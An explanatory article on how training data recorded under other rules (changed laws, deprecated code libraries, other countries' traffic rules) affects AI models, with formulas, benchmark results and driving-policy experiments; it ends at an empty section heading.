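# Training AI models on behavior recorded under rules other than those of deployment

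## The problem and the four possible responses

AI models learn much of what they do from records of behavior, such as legal opinions, forum posts, driving logs, customer emails, and computer code. Every such record comes from a place and time with its own rules, and the model may be deployed under different ones. An answer that was right under the original rules can then be wrong when the model repeats it.

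German tenancy law provides an example. A landlord gives notice, and the tenant, who cannot find another flat, objects by email on grounds of hardship. Until the end of 2024 that objection was invalid, because section 574b of the German Civil Code required it in writing, which generally means with a handwritten signature. The Bundestag then adopted the *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), an act to cut paperwork, which replaced "schriftlich" (in writing) with "in Textform" (in text form), a requirement that an email meets. The change took effect on 1 January 2025 (Deutscher Mieterbund, 2025). *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) turns the dispute into a test question for language models. Years of legal advice to print and sign the objection were correct when given, but a model that has learned that advice well will wrongly answer a tenant in February 2025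 that the email was invalid.

A behavior's rule regime, or regime for short, is the set of laws, norms, conventions or incentives in force where the behavior was recorded. The deployment regime is the one under which people will use the trained model.

### Five kinds of mismatch

Regimes can differ by era. In 1960, many American doctors kept a cancer diagnosis from the patient, and a doctor who did so now would be in trouble. Regimes can also differ by law or place. In New York, one party to a phone call may record it without asking the other, while California generally requires everyone's consent. Community norms differ even between similar websites. Wikipedia's editors remove unsourced theories that a fan wiki's editors would welcome. The platform matters too, since the writer of a 280-character post leaves out reservations they would have put in a letter.

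The last kind is incentive. People act differently when the payoffs change, so their old behavior becomes a poor guide to what they will do. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives an example: a new interest rate or loan policy can alter the risk of a loan even if nothing else about the parties has changed.

These kinds overlap. The tenant's email belongs to both law and era, and a platform's length limit soon makes brevity a community norm.

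### How the records enter a model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its basic training task is next-token prediction, in which the developer runs real text through the network and adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

Developers train models in stages. Pretraining uses a massive and varied body of text. Post-training uses examples or rewards to shape the model into an assistant, often with orders of magnitude less data. Many developers now add midtraining between the two, using a chosen mixture with more code, mathematics and worked instructions. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) reports that midtraining typically uses less data than pretraining and more than post-training. *OctoThinker* (2025) reports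 that the term may have first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024 and has no widely agreed precise definition. Records made under rules other than those of deployment can enter at any of these stages, and developers can respond to them at any stage.

Robots and self-driving cars often learn by imitation learning, in which a model learns to do what a recorded actor did in the same situation. The actor may have relied on information that the recording lacks, a known weakness of the method that *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes. The regime is often part of this missing information. For example, a driver knows what country the road is in, but a log of speeds and steering angles may not include it. Next-token prediction is also a form of imitation learning, with the text so far as the situation and the next token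 as the action, so the same formula applies to both.

### What pooled training learns

Write *s* for the situation, *a* for the action in the record and *r* for the regime under which the actor chose it. Pooled training is training on records from several regimes with nothing to say which record came from which. The usual training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so the model moves toward

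p(a | s) = Σᵣ p(r | s) · p(a | s, r)

Across all the records of situation *s*, the frequency of action *a* is p(a | s). This is the average of p(a | s, r), how often people under each regime *r* took that action, weighted by p(r | s), that regime's share of the records. The probability needed for deployment is p(a | s, r\*), where r\* is the deployment regime. The weights p(r | s) depend on who happened to leave records, which has no bearing on what is right under r\*.

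This differs from a change in which situations occur. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business that predicts its customers' behavior and whose customer base might change. If each type of customer still behaves as before, p(s) has changed but p(a | s) has not, which statisticians call covariate shift. *A Scalable Approach to Covariate and Concept Drift Management* (2024) lists reweighting as a remedy, which means giving more weight to training examples of the situations that are now common. Reweighting by situation doesn't help in the tenant example, because the situation is the same and the right answer has changed. The same literature calls this concept drift or concept shift.

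Which of the two labels applies depends partly on what the records contain. If every record states its regime, the regime becomes part of the situation. In that case p(a | s, r) is the same in training and deployment, and only the mix of regimes differs. If the records omit the regime, the same change looks like a change in the right answer.

Random errors are a different problem, because training averages much of them away. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to recognize handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labeled examples for every correct one, and the networks still got more than 90% of test digits right. A hundred random labels spread over ten digits come to about ten each, so the correct label still puts the true digit ahead by one. Records from another regime all give the same wrong answer, so averaging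 does not correct them.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared random errors with errors that follow a false rule by training language models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared with a correct and an incorrect solution. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, measured against every error that the generator could have produced. A model that only copied frequencies would give it 50%. When one false rule produced all the errors of a problem type, the correct solution received 48.8%, or 49.3% after a control for length. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, it stayed between 49% and 51%. When 20% of the training solutions were correct and 80% followed the false rule, the model ranked the false solution higher in 90% of pairs.

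A consistent false rule reasonably represents a second regime, and the even split matches the mixture formula's prediction. The models are small, and the subject is formal mathematics. With one consistent rule of a different construction, the correct solution came out ahead, 55.6% to 44.4%, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. Still, it would be unwise to rely on training alone to discount records made under other rules.

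### The four responses in numbers

Suppose 1,000 records all describe the same yes-or-no question. The answer is "yes" in all 700 records made under regime A and "no" in all 300 made under regime B. The model will be deployed under regime B.

Keeping the data as it is means pooled training. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. If it samples its answers from its probabilities, it is wrong 70% of the time. If it always gives its most probable answer, it is wrong every time. Ten times as much data with the same mix would not change either figure.

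Filtering means removing records, or parts of them, before training. Removing the 700 records from A eliminates the error but also discards 70% of the data.

Rewriting replaces a record with an altered version that either fits the deployment regime or explains the original. In the example, a rewriter changes 700 answers from "yes" to "no", the error again falls to zero, and the number of records stays at 1,000. But the rewriter must know what B requires, and the altered records falsely show people under A saying "no", which is a problem if somebody later asks about an old dispute. A version that explains the original ("under A's rules the answer was yes") avoids this problem and works much like a tag.

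Tagging adds a label or sentence to each record that states its source, date, place, quality or rules. The model then learns p(a | s, tag), which is called conditional training, and the developer supplies the tag for B at deployment. The error is zero, all 1,000 records remain, and A's answers stay intact under A's tag.

Three of the four responses have looked equally good so far only because the sorting was assumed to be perfect. If the sorter misclassifies 10% of each regime's records, 70 records from A pass as B's and 30 from B pass as A's. The filter then keeps 340 records, of which 70 are "yes" records. The rewriter leaves the same 70 unchanged, but its output also includes 930 "no" records.

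| Response | Records kept | Wrong in B, answers drawn at random | Wrong in B, most probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping | 1,000 | 70% | 100% |
| Filtering, perfect sorting | 300 | 0% | 0% |
| Rewriting, perfect sorting | 1,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Tagging, perfect sorting | 1,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Filtering, 10% missorted | 340 | 21% | 0% |
| Rewriting, 10% missorted | 1,000 | 7% | 0% |
| Tagging, 10% missorted | 1,000 | 21% | 0% |

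On this one question, an imperfect tag does exactly as much harm as an imperfect filter. The argument for tagging is that it keeps everything else a model can learn from the records. From seven hundred opinions on tenancy law, a model can also learn German grammar, what a lease is and how a lawyer builds an argument, and the filter discards all of that.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory for Conditional Generative Modeling on Multiple Data Sources*, worked out how much such sharing can be worth. They compared one model trained on *K* labeled sources with *K* separate models, one per source, and derived an upper bound on the average error in each case. In the cases they worked through, the joint bound is smaller by the factor

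√(1 − ((K − 1)/K) · β)

where β runs from 0, for sources with nothing in common, to 1, for identical ones. Two regimes that are nine-tenths alike give √(1 − 0.45), or about 0.74. Two regimes with nothing in common give 1, and the extra data buys nothing. These are bounds on an average over all the sources, so a single small regime may gain more or less than the factor suggests, and the proof assumes correct labels and a model able to represent the truth. Experiments with image generators pointed the same way.

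Tagging also has to happen in training, because telling a model "you are in B" may do little if the records never mentioned a regime. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) proved a strong version of this in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a learner sees 70% "yes" and 30% "no". It may be that A's people say "yes", B's say "no", and A supplied 70% of the records, or that the answers are reversed and A supplied 30%. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, and a learner that picks the wrong one will be wrong in B every time, even if it knows it is in B. The theorem covers cases where the regime does not affect how events unfold and where both the mix of regimes and the measure of success are unknown. The problem goes away if success means the same thing under every regime. A reward signal from the place of deployment can also make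 the data usable.

### When the text gives the regime away

Real records are seldom so bare. Suppose that some phrase, say the name of a court, occurs in 80% of B's records and 20% of A's. By Bayes' rule, a model that meets the phrase should put the probability of B at

p(B | s, cue) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

When the phrase is present, the chance of a wrong "yes" drops from 70% to 37%. The phrase is missing in a fifth of B's cases. Its absence is evidence for A, so the chance of error in those cases rises to 90%. The average error rate across all of B's cases is about 48%. A model that always gives its most probable answer errs only in the 20% of B's cases without the phrase.

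When cues are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Each phrase of this kind is four times as common in B as in A, so two of them raise the odds for B from 3:7 to 48:7, or 87%, and a third raises the probability to about 96%. A long document full of place names and dates may therefore need no tag, while a short question from a user may badly need one. A perfect tag is a cue that never occurs in the other regime.

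There is some evidence that language models do something like this. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that models learn from examples in a prompt by inferring a hidden concept that the examples share, and reproduced the effect with small models on synthetic text. A regime could well be such a concept. But actual models fall short of the ideal calculation. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that the more often a subject appears in training data, the more likely a model is to give the memorized answer instead of the one in its prompt. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found models in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* that could tell old Chinese statutes from new ones but mostly applied the new ones to old disputes.

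Imitation learning adds another problem, which Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, for learners that can work out a hidden context from the history of an episode. A learner trained only on fixed recordings treats its own earlier actions as though the expert had taken them. If it acts early on a guess that regime A applies, it then counts that action as evidence for A and may keep making the same guess.

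### Regimes that no record covers

If the model is deployed under a new regime C that is absent from its training data, the mixture has no term for C, so no choice of weights can produce p(a | s, C). Filtering for C leaves no records, and a tag for C has no examples behind it. A rewriter could put C's answers into the old records, but only with knowledge of C from another source. Tennenholtz and colleagues give the formal counterpart: if a context can arise in use but never occurs in the expert's data, the data cannot identify what the expert would do there. A model trained on the rules of forty countries may still predict those of a forty-first, and may do so well where they resemble the others.

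The German tenant was in this position on 1 January 2025. Prior and colleagues tested two models on questions that depended on recent statutory amendments made after the models were trained. The models reached the right outcome in 24% and 40% of cases, and the judge gave neither model full marks for legal reasoning on any question. When given the statute text in force on the relevant date, the same models reached the right outcome in 83% to 87% of cases and earned full marks for reasoning in about half.

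## What models learn from unlabeled records of changing rules

Change over time is the easiest kind of mismatch to study by experiment, because web archives record when they collected each page. A researcher can train one model on pages collected up to 2013 and another on pages collected up to 2022, then compare them. Such experiments measure temporal drift, which is change in facts, language or rules that makes older data less suited to present use.

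### Experiments on the age of training data

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 language models of 1.5 billion parameters each for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They used most of the models to test choices such as quality and toxicity filters, and four to test the effect of the data's age. For those four, they rebuilt C4, a widely used collection of cleaned English web pages, leaving out everything collected after 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022.

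The researchers then fine-tuned each model, or trained it further, on five tasks from news, Twitter and science. Each task had training and test examples sorted by year. They fine-tuned every model on each year's examples separately and tested it on every year. If fine-tuning could make up for outdated pretraining, then after fine-tuning on 2019 examples, a model pretrained on pages up to 2013 would do as well on 2019 tests as one pretrained on pages up to 2019.

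Models pretrained on data from a different period than the test did worse on average, even after fine-tuning on the full set of examples from the right period. The study's index of performance lost per year of mismatch was 0.41 for pretraining data, about a seventh of the 2.84 for fine-tuning data. Newer data also hurt performance on older tests. Models with 2022 data did worse on tests from the Obama years than models with older data, although the drop was steeper when the test was newer than the data. In a much smaller model, with 20 million parameters, the average effect of pretraining age was nearly zero (0.08).

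These models are history by now, and four cutoff years are few. Later work supports the main finding, though. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, took three large web corpora, the longest running from 2013 to 2025, and trained a separate model of 411 million parameters on each year of each. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year *t* of a model trained on year *s*, the cost of the mismatch is

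ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Subtracting L(t, t) corrects for the fact that some years' text is harder to predict than others'. The excess loss was smallest between neighboring years and grew smoothly as the years got further apart. It was larger when a model trained on earlier text predicted later text than the reverse, and deployed models always work in the earlier-to-later direction.

Some of this drift comes from changes in the archive rather than in the world. All three corpora draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which widened its coverage in 2017. The number of sites then doubled in one corpus and tripled in the other two. A bigger problem is that loss on web text also rises when new situations appear, even if the rules stay the same. A model trained on 2013 pages does badly on 2021 pages partly because the word COVID was not in its training data. Nobody has worked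 out how much of the excess loss comes from situations that stayed the same while the right answer changed, and it may be a small part.

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) came somewhat closer by testing subjects that change at different speeds. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on 114 monthly releases of Common Crawl, from May 2013 to July 2024, one month at a time. In some runs, each round used only the newest month. Other runs also replayed older pages, and one variant gave every month so far an equal share, which amounts to pooled training across time.

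The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter models on text from the month their training had reached. Each result is the model's log-perplexity minus that of a model trained from scratch on all the months together. Higher log-perplexity means worse prediction, and a difference of 0.1 means perplexity is about a tenth higher.

| Test text | Newest month only | All months so far, equally |
|---|---|---|
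| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | +0.119 |
| Stack Overflow answers | +0.045 | +0.087 |
| NumPy documentation | +0.070 | +0.038 |
| Mathematics answers on Stack Exchange | +0.030 | −0.025 |

Old pages helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a numerical computing library that dates from 1995. They hurt with Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, and with PyTorch, a machine-learning library that came out in 2016. To explain the PyTorch result, Li and colleagues point to the replay of pages from before PyTorch existed. Those pages cannot contain outdated PyTorch code, but they take up room in the training data.

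How much a developer should favor recent data depends on the subject. Thomas and colleagues compared training on all data up to a cutoff with training on only the last five years. The recent data usually gave better predictions of the next year's general web text and medical abstracts, but had no clear advantage on arXiv research papers. They suggest sampling old data less often as it ages rather than discarding it. Recency mattered more consistently when labeled examples were scarce. In a test with software vulnerabilities, a model fine-tuned on the latest year's examples beat one fine-tuned on the same number from all earlier years by an average of 2.63 percentage points, and did better in every year and with every number of examples tested.

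### Old and new law in Chinese courts

Huang and colleagues used TALD-Bench, a set of 51,956 Chinese civil judgments issued between 2022 and 2024, to test whether models apply the right rule to a dispute, which loss on web text can't show. In 2021 a new Civil Code replaced China's separate statutes on contracts, property, marriage and other matters. A court that hears a contract case in 2023 must generally still apply the old Contract Law if the decisive events took place in 2016, with exceptions such as when the Code fills a gap in the old law. Half of the judgments cite the old statutes and half cite the Code.

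The model receives the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and must name the provisions that apply, each in the right version. The score is the number of correct matches divided by the number of provisions that either the court or the model named. If the court cited two provisions and the model names both, one in the wrong version, and adds an irrelevant third, it scores one third. Because a case can receive partial credit, a score of 0.25 doesn't mean that the model got a quarter of the cases right.

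The researchers tested nine models four times on random samples of 100 old-law and 100 new-law cases. All nine scored above 0.70 on the new-law cases and below 0.25 on the old-law cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the widest gap (0.820 versus 0.014). Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors, weighted by the number of laws a case required, came from citing the Civil Code where an earlier statute governed. The reverse error accounted for no more than 14%.

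The models could mostly recognize the old law and state when it applies, but they did not apply it. To check whether they lacked knowledge of the old law, the researchers showed them 50 provisions and asked whether each came from the Code or from the statute before it. The models were right 88% to 100% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. All of them also scored above 80% on 16 questions about which law governs under stated conditions.

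In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to recite Chinese criminal and procedural provisions as they stood in a given year, across 13 amendment versions from 2000 to 2025. Every model did best on the 2021 and 2022 versions and worse on earlier and later ones. This is a reason to be careful about saying that a model "knows" a version of the law, since picking a text's source from two options is much easier than producing the text. Some of the old-law failures in TALD-Bench may come from weak recall.

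Weak recall cannot be the whole story, because a reminder helped a great deal. Huang and colleagues added a weak hint to the prompt, telling the model to consider when the events happened and whether the law applies retroactively, without saying which version to choose. A strong hint added a short summary of the legal rules. These are some of the scores on old-law cases ("thinking" means that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers):

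| Model and setting | No hint | Weak hint | Strong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B, thinking | 0.028 | 0.386 | 0.512 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium effort | 0.131 | 0.503 | 0.489 |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 0.196 | 0.472 | 0.486 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 0.092 | 0.394 | 0.436 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 0.014 | 0.113 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-30B, no thinking | 0.292 | 0.264 | 0.164 |

Hints affected the models very differently. Most models that reasoned at length improved a lot, while Claude Opus 4.6 improved little. The small Qwen model that answered immediately had the best score without hints, but got worse with each hint. More reasoning without a hint did not reliably raise scores. For example, Qwen3-30B's score fell from 0.292 to 0.020 when it was allowed to think.

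The researchers tested the hints only on old-law cases, so a hint that made a model cite old statutes more often, whatever the facts, would score as well as one that taught it to tell the cases apart. Their supplementary results for newer models suggest that this is a real concern. Without reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.124 on old-law cases and 0.788 on new-law cases. At medium reasoning effort, it scored 0.410 and 0.682. The old-law gain is larger than the new-law loss, so the model improved overall, but part of the change is a shift from citing new law by default towards citing old law by default. Every configuration of GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 that the researchers tested still did better on new law than on old.

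### German and Korean tests

The benchmark by Prior and colleagues, the source of the German tenant example, contains 312 questions. In 115 of them, the law changed after the models were trained, so the models inevitably gave outdated answers. The other 197 pose the reverse problem, because the facts predate the change in the law.

One of these questions concerns a driver whom the police stopped in March 2017. An officer ordered a blood sample without asking a judge, although one was on duty. The order was unlawful because German law did not allow this for drunk driving until August 2017. On the 113 questions of this kind that depend on a single provision, GPT-5.2 reached the right outcome in 50% of cases, DeepSeek V3.2 in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 35%. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so 50% is not much better than guessing.

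These figures are a little unfair to the models. Their instructions were to rely solely on the legal texts provided and to decline if the information was insufficient, but in this condition they were given no texts. Claude declined 25 of the 113 questions and DeepSeek declined 19. But GPT-5.2 declined only one, and it still earned full marks for applying the right version of the law in only 35% of cases.

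The Chinese study found a preference for new law, but Prior and colleagues call their own evidence for recency bias mixed. They compared questions about events before and after October 2014 and found a significant difference only when the models could search the web, where scores on the later events were 0.20 to 0.24 higher. They attribute this to search engines favoring fresh pages and returning the current statute when the question needs an old one. For GPT-5.2, web search slightly lowered the share of correct outcomes, from 50% to 47%. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Huang and colleagues measured how often the current version displaced the right one, while the 2014 comparison measures how well models handle older events. An older version of the law governs the events both before and after that date.

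*CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026), a Korean benchmark, shows the preference more clearly. It gave models the summary of a judgment and an explicit description of how the law later changed. The models had to pick, from four combinations of dates for the act and the trial, the one under which a court would reach the same conclusion. Guessing gives 25%. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 was right in 60% of the cases under the new norm and 5% of those under the old one. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was right in 62% and 0%, respectively.

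Scores that far below chance mean that something led the models away from the right answer. The prompt stated the change, so ignorance of it can't be the cause. More reasoning helped here under both norms. At high effort, GPT-5 reached 77% under the new norm and 49% under the old, so the gap narrowed but did not close. The benchmark is small, with 100 questions of this type built from 54 precedents.

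### Deprecated programming interfaces

The rules of software libraries change more often than laws do. When the maintainers of a library deprecate a function, they discourage its use, usually name a replacement, and plan to remove the old one later. PyTorch's maintainers, for example, replaced `torch.gels` with `torch.lstsq` in 2019, and replaced that with `torch.linalg.lstsq` in 2021. Code that followed the documentation in 2020 is now outdated, and much of it is still online.

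Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 such replacements from eight Python libraries and found 28,125 functions in public code that used either the old or the new version. They cut each function off just before the call and had seven models, GPT-3.5 and six smaller code models, write the next line. In most cases, that line used neither version. When it did use one, it was the deprecated one 25% to 38% of the time.

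That overall rate mostly reflects how the researchers built the test, in which 32% of the functions came from outdated code. The models used the deprecated call in 70% to 90% of cases when the preceding lines came from an outdated function, and in 9% to 18% when they came from an up-to-date one. So the models largely followed the surrounding code, as expected from the earlier calculation with court names.

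The differences between libraries fit the same explanation. Rates were below 20% for NumPy but between 50% and 70% for PyTorch, which had moved many functions without changing how programmers use them. The code around the old call then looks like the code around the new one, so the context does little to distinguish them.

Naming a library's version helped much less than showing the import statements. *VersiCode* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could fill in a missing name in code written for a particular release of a library. When the import statements were shown, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 71.15% of cases if the prompt named the release and 71.01% if it did not. When the release was named but the import statements were left out, it succeeded in 52.80%. Many functions work the same way in every release, so the version number was often of no use, but a difference of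 0.14 points is still very small. In a separate test, accuracy was lower for newer releases, falling with each release year from 2015 to 2023.

It is unclear whether the leading models of late 2026 still write deprecated calls at anything like these rates. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) treats this as a current problem and tries to remove deprecated calls from trained models, but it studies three small open models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. The 2024 test also allowed only one short completion. A coding agent that runs its own code will often see a warning or an error message and can correct the call, so a current model could still tend to write deprecated calls but do less harm.

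### Does old data pull a model into the past?

Many people expect a model trained on unlabeled records of changing rules to favor the old rules, because old records outnumber new ones for years after a rule changes and pooled training weights each record equally. If this were the main problem, the model's errors should mostly be cases where it applies an old rule in place of a new one.

In the Chinese and Korean tests, the models favored the newer rules by a wide margin. They favored the old rule in the German tenant's case, but there they had no records made under the new one. Only the programming studies seem to fit the expected pattern, in which old records prevail although newer ones are available, and even there the outcome depended heavily on context. The direction can also differ between tasks for the same model. When Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6, scores on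 questions about the news were higher for more recent articles, while scores on predicting citations in research papers were lower for more recent papers.

Most of these results fit better with a pattern in which one regime becomes the default and the model retains the others without selecting them. In the mixture formula, the knowledge probes suggest that the models are fairly good at p(a | s, r), choosing the right action once the regime is given. The case scores suggest that they are bad at p(r | s), working out which regime applies. If the model always writes its most probable answer, even a modest bias towards the Civil Code is enough to cause a severe failure.

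Something similar happens with plain facts. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that correctly names Nawaz Sharif as Pakistan's prime minister in 1992 but gives the same name for 1970, 1995 and 2010. When the researchers deleted the year from questions about old news, six models still correctly answered 52% to 60% of the questions they had got right with the year included. Some of those questions had only one possible answer even without the year, so this doesn't prove that the models ignored it, but it suggests that models can score well on dated questions while making little use of the date.

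Models switched regimes readily in the programming results, probably because the cue was different. In training files, outdated calls appear next to other outdated code, and a model can learn the connection from that alone. The year 2016 in a statement of facts is a much weaker cue. A 2018 judgment and a 2022 commentary on the Civil Code might both discuss a contract signed in 2016, and the year points to the old law only through a rule about retroactivity. A hint that mentions retroactivity supplies this missing step, which would explain why it helps models that reason at length and does little for those that answer at once. This explanation is a conjecture, but it is consistent with the numbers.

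It is less clear why a model defaults to one regime over another. The reason may be the amount of text from each. The Civil Code reform was large and much discussed, whereas old PyTorch code stays in public repositories long after anyone has reason to write about it. Post-training might also set the default, if the people or programs that grade a model's answers reward current law. Or the model may treat any question without an explicit date as being about the present, which is usually what the person asking wants. Defaulting to current law is sensible for most users and does harm mainly when the question concerns old events.

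The benchmark results don't show which of these explanations is right, because nobody outside the companies knows what the commercial models were trained on. Huang and colleagues cannot say how many old-law and new-law judgments any of the nine models they tested was trained on. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues had to use counts from public code as a stand-in for GPT-3.5's training data. The studies that do control the training data, such as those by Longpre and colleagues and Li and colleagues, measure task scores or text prediction rather than how a model chooses between two laws.

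An experiment could settle the matter by training models from scratch on judgments under old and new law in known proportions, such as 50 to 50, 80 to 20 and 20 to 80, and testing them on dated cases before and after post-training. If the default followed the proportions, the amount of text would be the cause, and if it appeared only after post-training, the graders would be the cause. Krestnikov's mathematics models, trained on known mixes of correct and false solutions, are the closest test so far, but their problems had no dates.

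## Driving data from countries with other traffic rules

In driving experiments, unlike in the legal tests, researchers can trace a model's errors to its training data because they know which city each recording comes from. The rule is also exact: people drive on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore. A system that follows the wrong rule can face oncoming traffic within seconds.

### Copying drivers from another city

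A driving policy is a program that chooses a car's next move from what the car can observe. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained one policy on recordings from Boston and another on recordings from Singapore. Both sets came from nuPlan, a public dataset of real traffic, and each contained 3,200 nine-second scenes (eight hours). Another 800 scenes per city served as the test set.

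Ten times a second, the policy receives the car's speed and goal, the positions of vehicles within 100 meters, and the nearby lanes and road edges, all measured relative to the car. The input doesn't include camera images or any label for the city or its traffic rules. The policy then gives a probability to each possible move. A move consists of how far the car goes forward, how far it goes sideways and how much it turns, with 256 options for each. Training raises the probability of the move the recorded driver made, as next-token prediction does with words.

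In the test, a simulator starts each car where a recorded car had been, and the policy drives all the moving cars. A car succeeds if it gets within two meters of its goal in nine seconds.

| Recordings from | Tested in | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 55.8% |
| Boston | Singapore | 42.3% |
| Boston | Singapore, mirrored map | 44.0% |
| Singapore | Singapore | 55.5% |
| Singapore | Boston | 36.7% |
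| Singapore | Boston, mirrored map | 38.2% |

Each policy does badly even in the city it was trained on, since eight hours is little data for imitation. A car that drifts slightly off the recorded paths soon reaches situations where the data has no example of how to get back. But both policies did worse in the other city. In one Boston scene, a car running the Singapore policy moved to the left and hit another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. By the end, three of the four cars had collided and none had reached its goal. The Boston policy caused the same kind of crash in Singapore, where two approaching cars each drifted to their right and hit each other.

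Driving on the wrong side of the road explains little of the drop, though it is the most visible error. When the researchers mirrored the map of Singapore so that its traffic kept right, like Boston's, the Boston policy recovered only 1.7 of the 13.5 percentage points it had lost. On a mirrored map of Boston, the Singapore policy recovered 1.5 of 18.8. Most of the loss seems to come from differences in street shape, such as Singapore's narrower lanes, which change the situations a policy faces but not the correct way to handle them.

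The types of failure point the same way. In Singapore, 36.0% of the Boston policy's attempts failed after the car left the road, 20.5% simply ran out of time, and only 3.9% failed with a collision. (The last figure may be too low, because a car that hit another and still reached its goal counted as a success.)

### Practicing on a map of the new city

Collecting recordings in every new city is slow and expensive, so Wang and colleagues used a map instead to adapt the Boston policy to Singapore. Their method, NOMAD, starts with rough figures for speed and traffic density and a lane-level map that includes the direction of traffic. A simple generator places cars in lanes, facing the way the lane runs, and gives each moving car a goal farther along. It creates eight random scenes for each of 3,200 map sections, for a total of 25,600 practice scenes.

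The cars then practice by self-play, in which copies of the same policy control all of them and learn from the results. A car earns 1 point for reaching its goal, and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. The reward has no term for keeping left, but a car that moves to the right is likely to miss its goal and meet oncoming cars, so keeping left earns a higher score.

A policy trained on this reward alone might reach its goals in ways that no human driver would. To prevent this, the training objective subtracts a penalty for departing from what the Boston policy would have done:

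0.08 × Σₐ π₀(a) · ln(π₀(a) / π(a))

Here π₀(a) is the probability that the original Boston policy gives to move *a*, and π(a) is the adapted policy's probability for the same move. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which the method averages over all the time steps. If the Boston policy moves right 90% of the time in some situation and the adapted policy only 10%, the sum is about 1.76 and the penalty about 0.14. Keeping habits that work in both cities, such as smooth acceleration, adds no penalty, so the policy changes mainly where an old habit works badly on the new map.

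After a billion steps of practice, success in Singapore rose from 42% to between 87% and 94%, depending on which saved version of the policy the researchers tested. Realism, which measures how closely the simulated driving resembles that of recorded local drivers, rose from 0.680 to between 0.757 and 0.770. The recorded drivers' own moves scored 0.806 after conversion to the policy's 256 options. The policy that copied Singapore drivers scored 0.701, so in this test a local map led to more realistic driving than eight hours of local recordings did. NOMAD also helped in the other direction, reducing failures in Boston from 63% to 14%. It helped about as much between Boston and Pittsburgh, where people drive on the right in both cities.

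Self-play on Boston scenes also improved the policy's driving in Singapore, but much less than self-play on Singapore scenes did. Self-play from scratch in Singapore produced a policy that succeeded almost every time but drove less like a human than the one first trained on recordings of Boston drivers. Adding Singapore recordings to the training brought only a modest further gain.

NOMAD was not tested entirely without local recordings. The researchers used recordings made in Singapore to estimate speeds and traffic density, although they argue that posted limits and traffic sensors would work as well. The adapted policy succeeded less often when the surrounding cars replayed recorded human driving instead of responding to it, but still far more often than the unadapted policy.

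### Learning without drivers to copy

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, used no human driving data. Their policies start from random parameters and learn by self-play on maps filled with simulated cars, pedestrians and roadworks. The researchers trained five policies on different collections of maps and tested each policy on its own collection and the others. A policy trained only on US cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, compared with 0.748 for one whose training maps included Singapore.

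With about 100 scenes per test, such a small difference is not meaningful. Realism scores are also not very sensitive to this error. In the NOMAD study, the Boston policy scored only about 0.02 lower on realism in Singapore than the local policy, despite the head-on crashes. A separate safety test is more informative because the policy drove one car among replayed recordings of left-hand traffic. The five policies averaged 0.833 out of 1 in Singapore, one of the best results for any location, although four of them had never practiced on left-hand roads.

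The likely reason is how TerraZero represents the rule. A driver in Boston keeps right and also follows the direction of their lane. Nearly every Boston recording fits both descriptions, so a policy that copies drivers has little evidence of which one is the rule. In TerraZero, each map stores the direction of every lane, and the reward penalizes a car whose heading departs from that direction. Following the lane direction remains correct in countries that drive on the left, and the policy can observe that direction in each situation.

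Wu and colleagues credit the random variation of car dynamics and rewards during training, but they report no experiment that isolates its effect. Learning by reward is not enough on its own, since the Boston policy gained much less in Singapore from self-play in Boston. Unlike TerraZero's policy, the Boston policy began by copying Boston drivers, was penalized for straying from their behavior, had no reward term for lane direction, and practiced on far fewer maps.

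### Mirroring the footage

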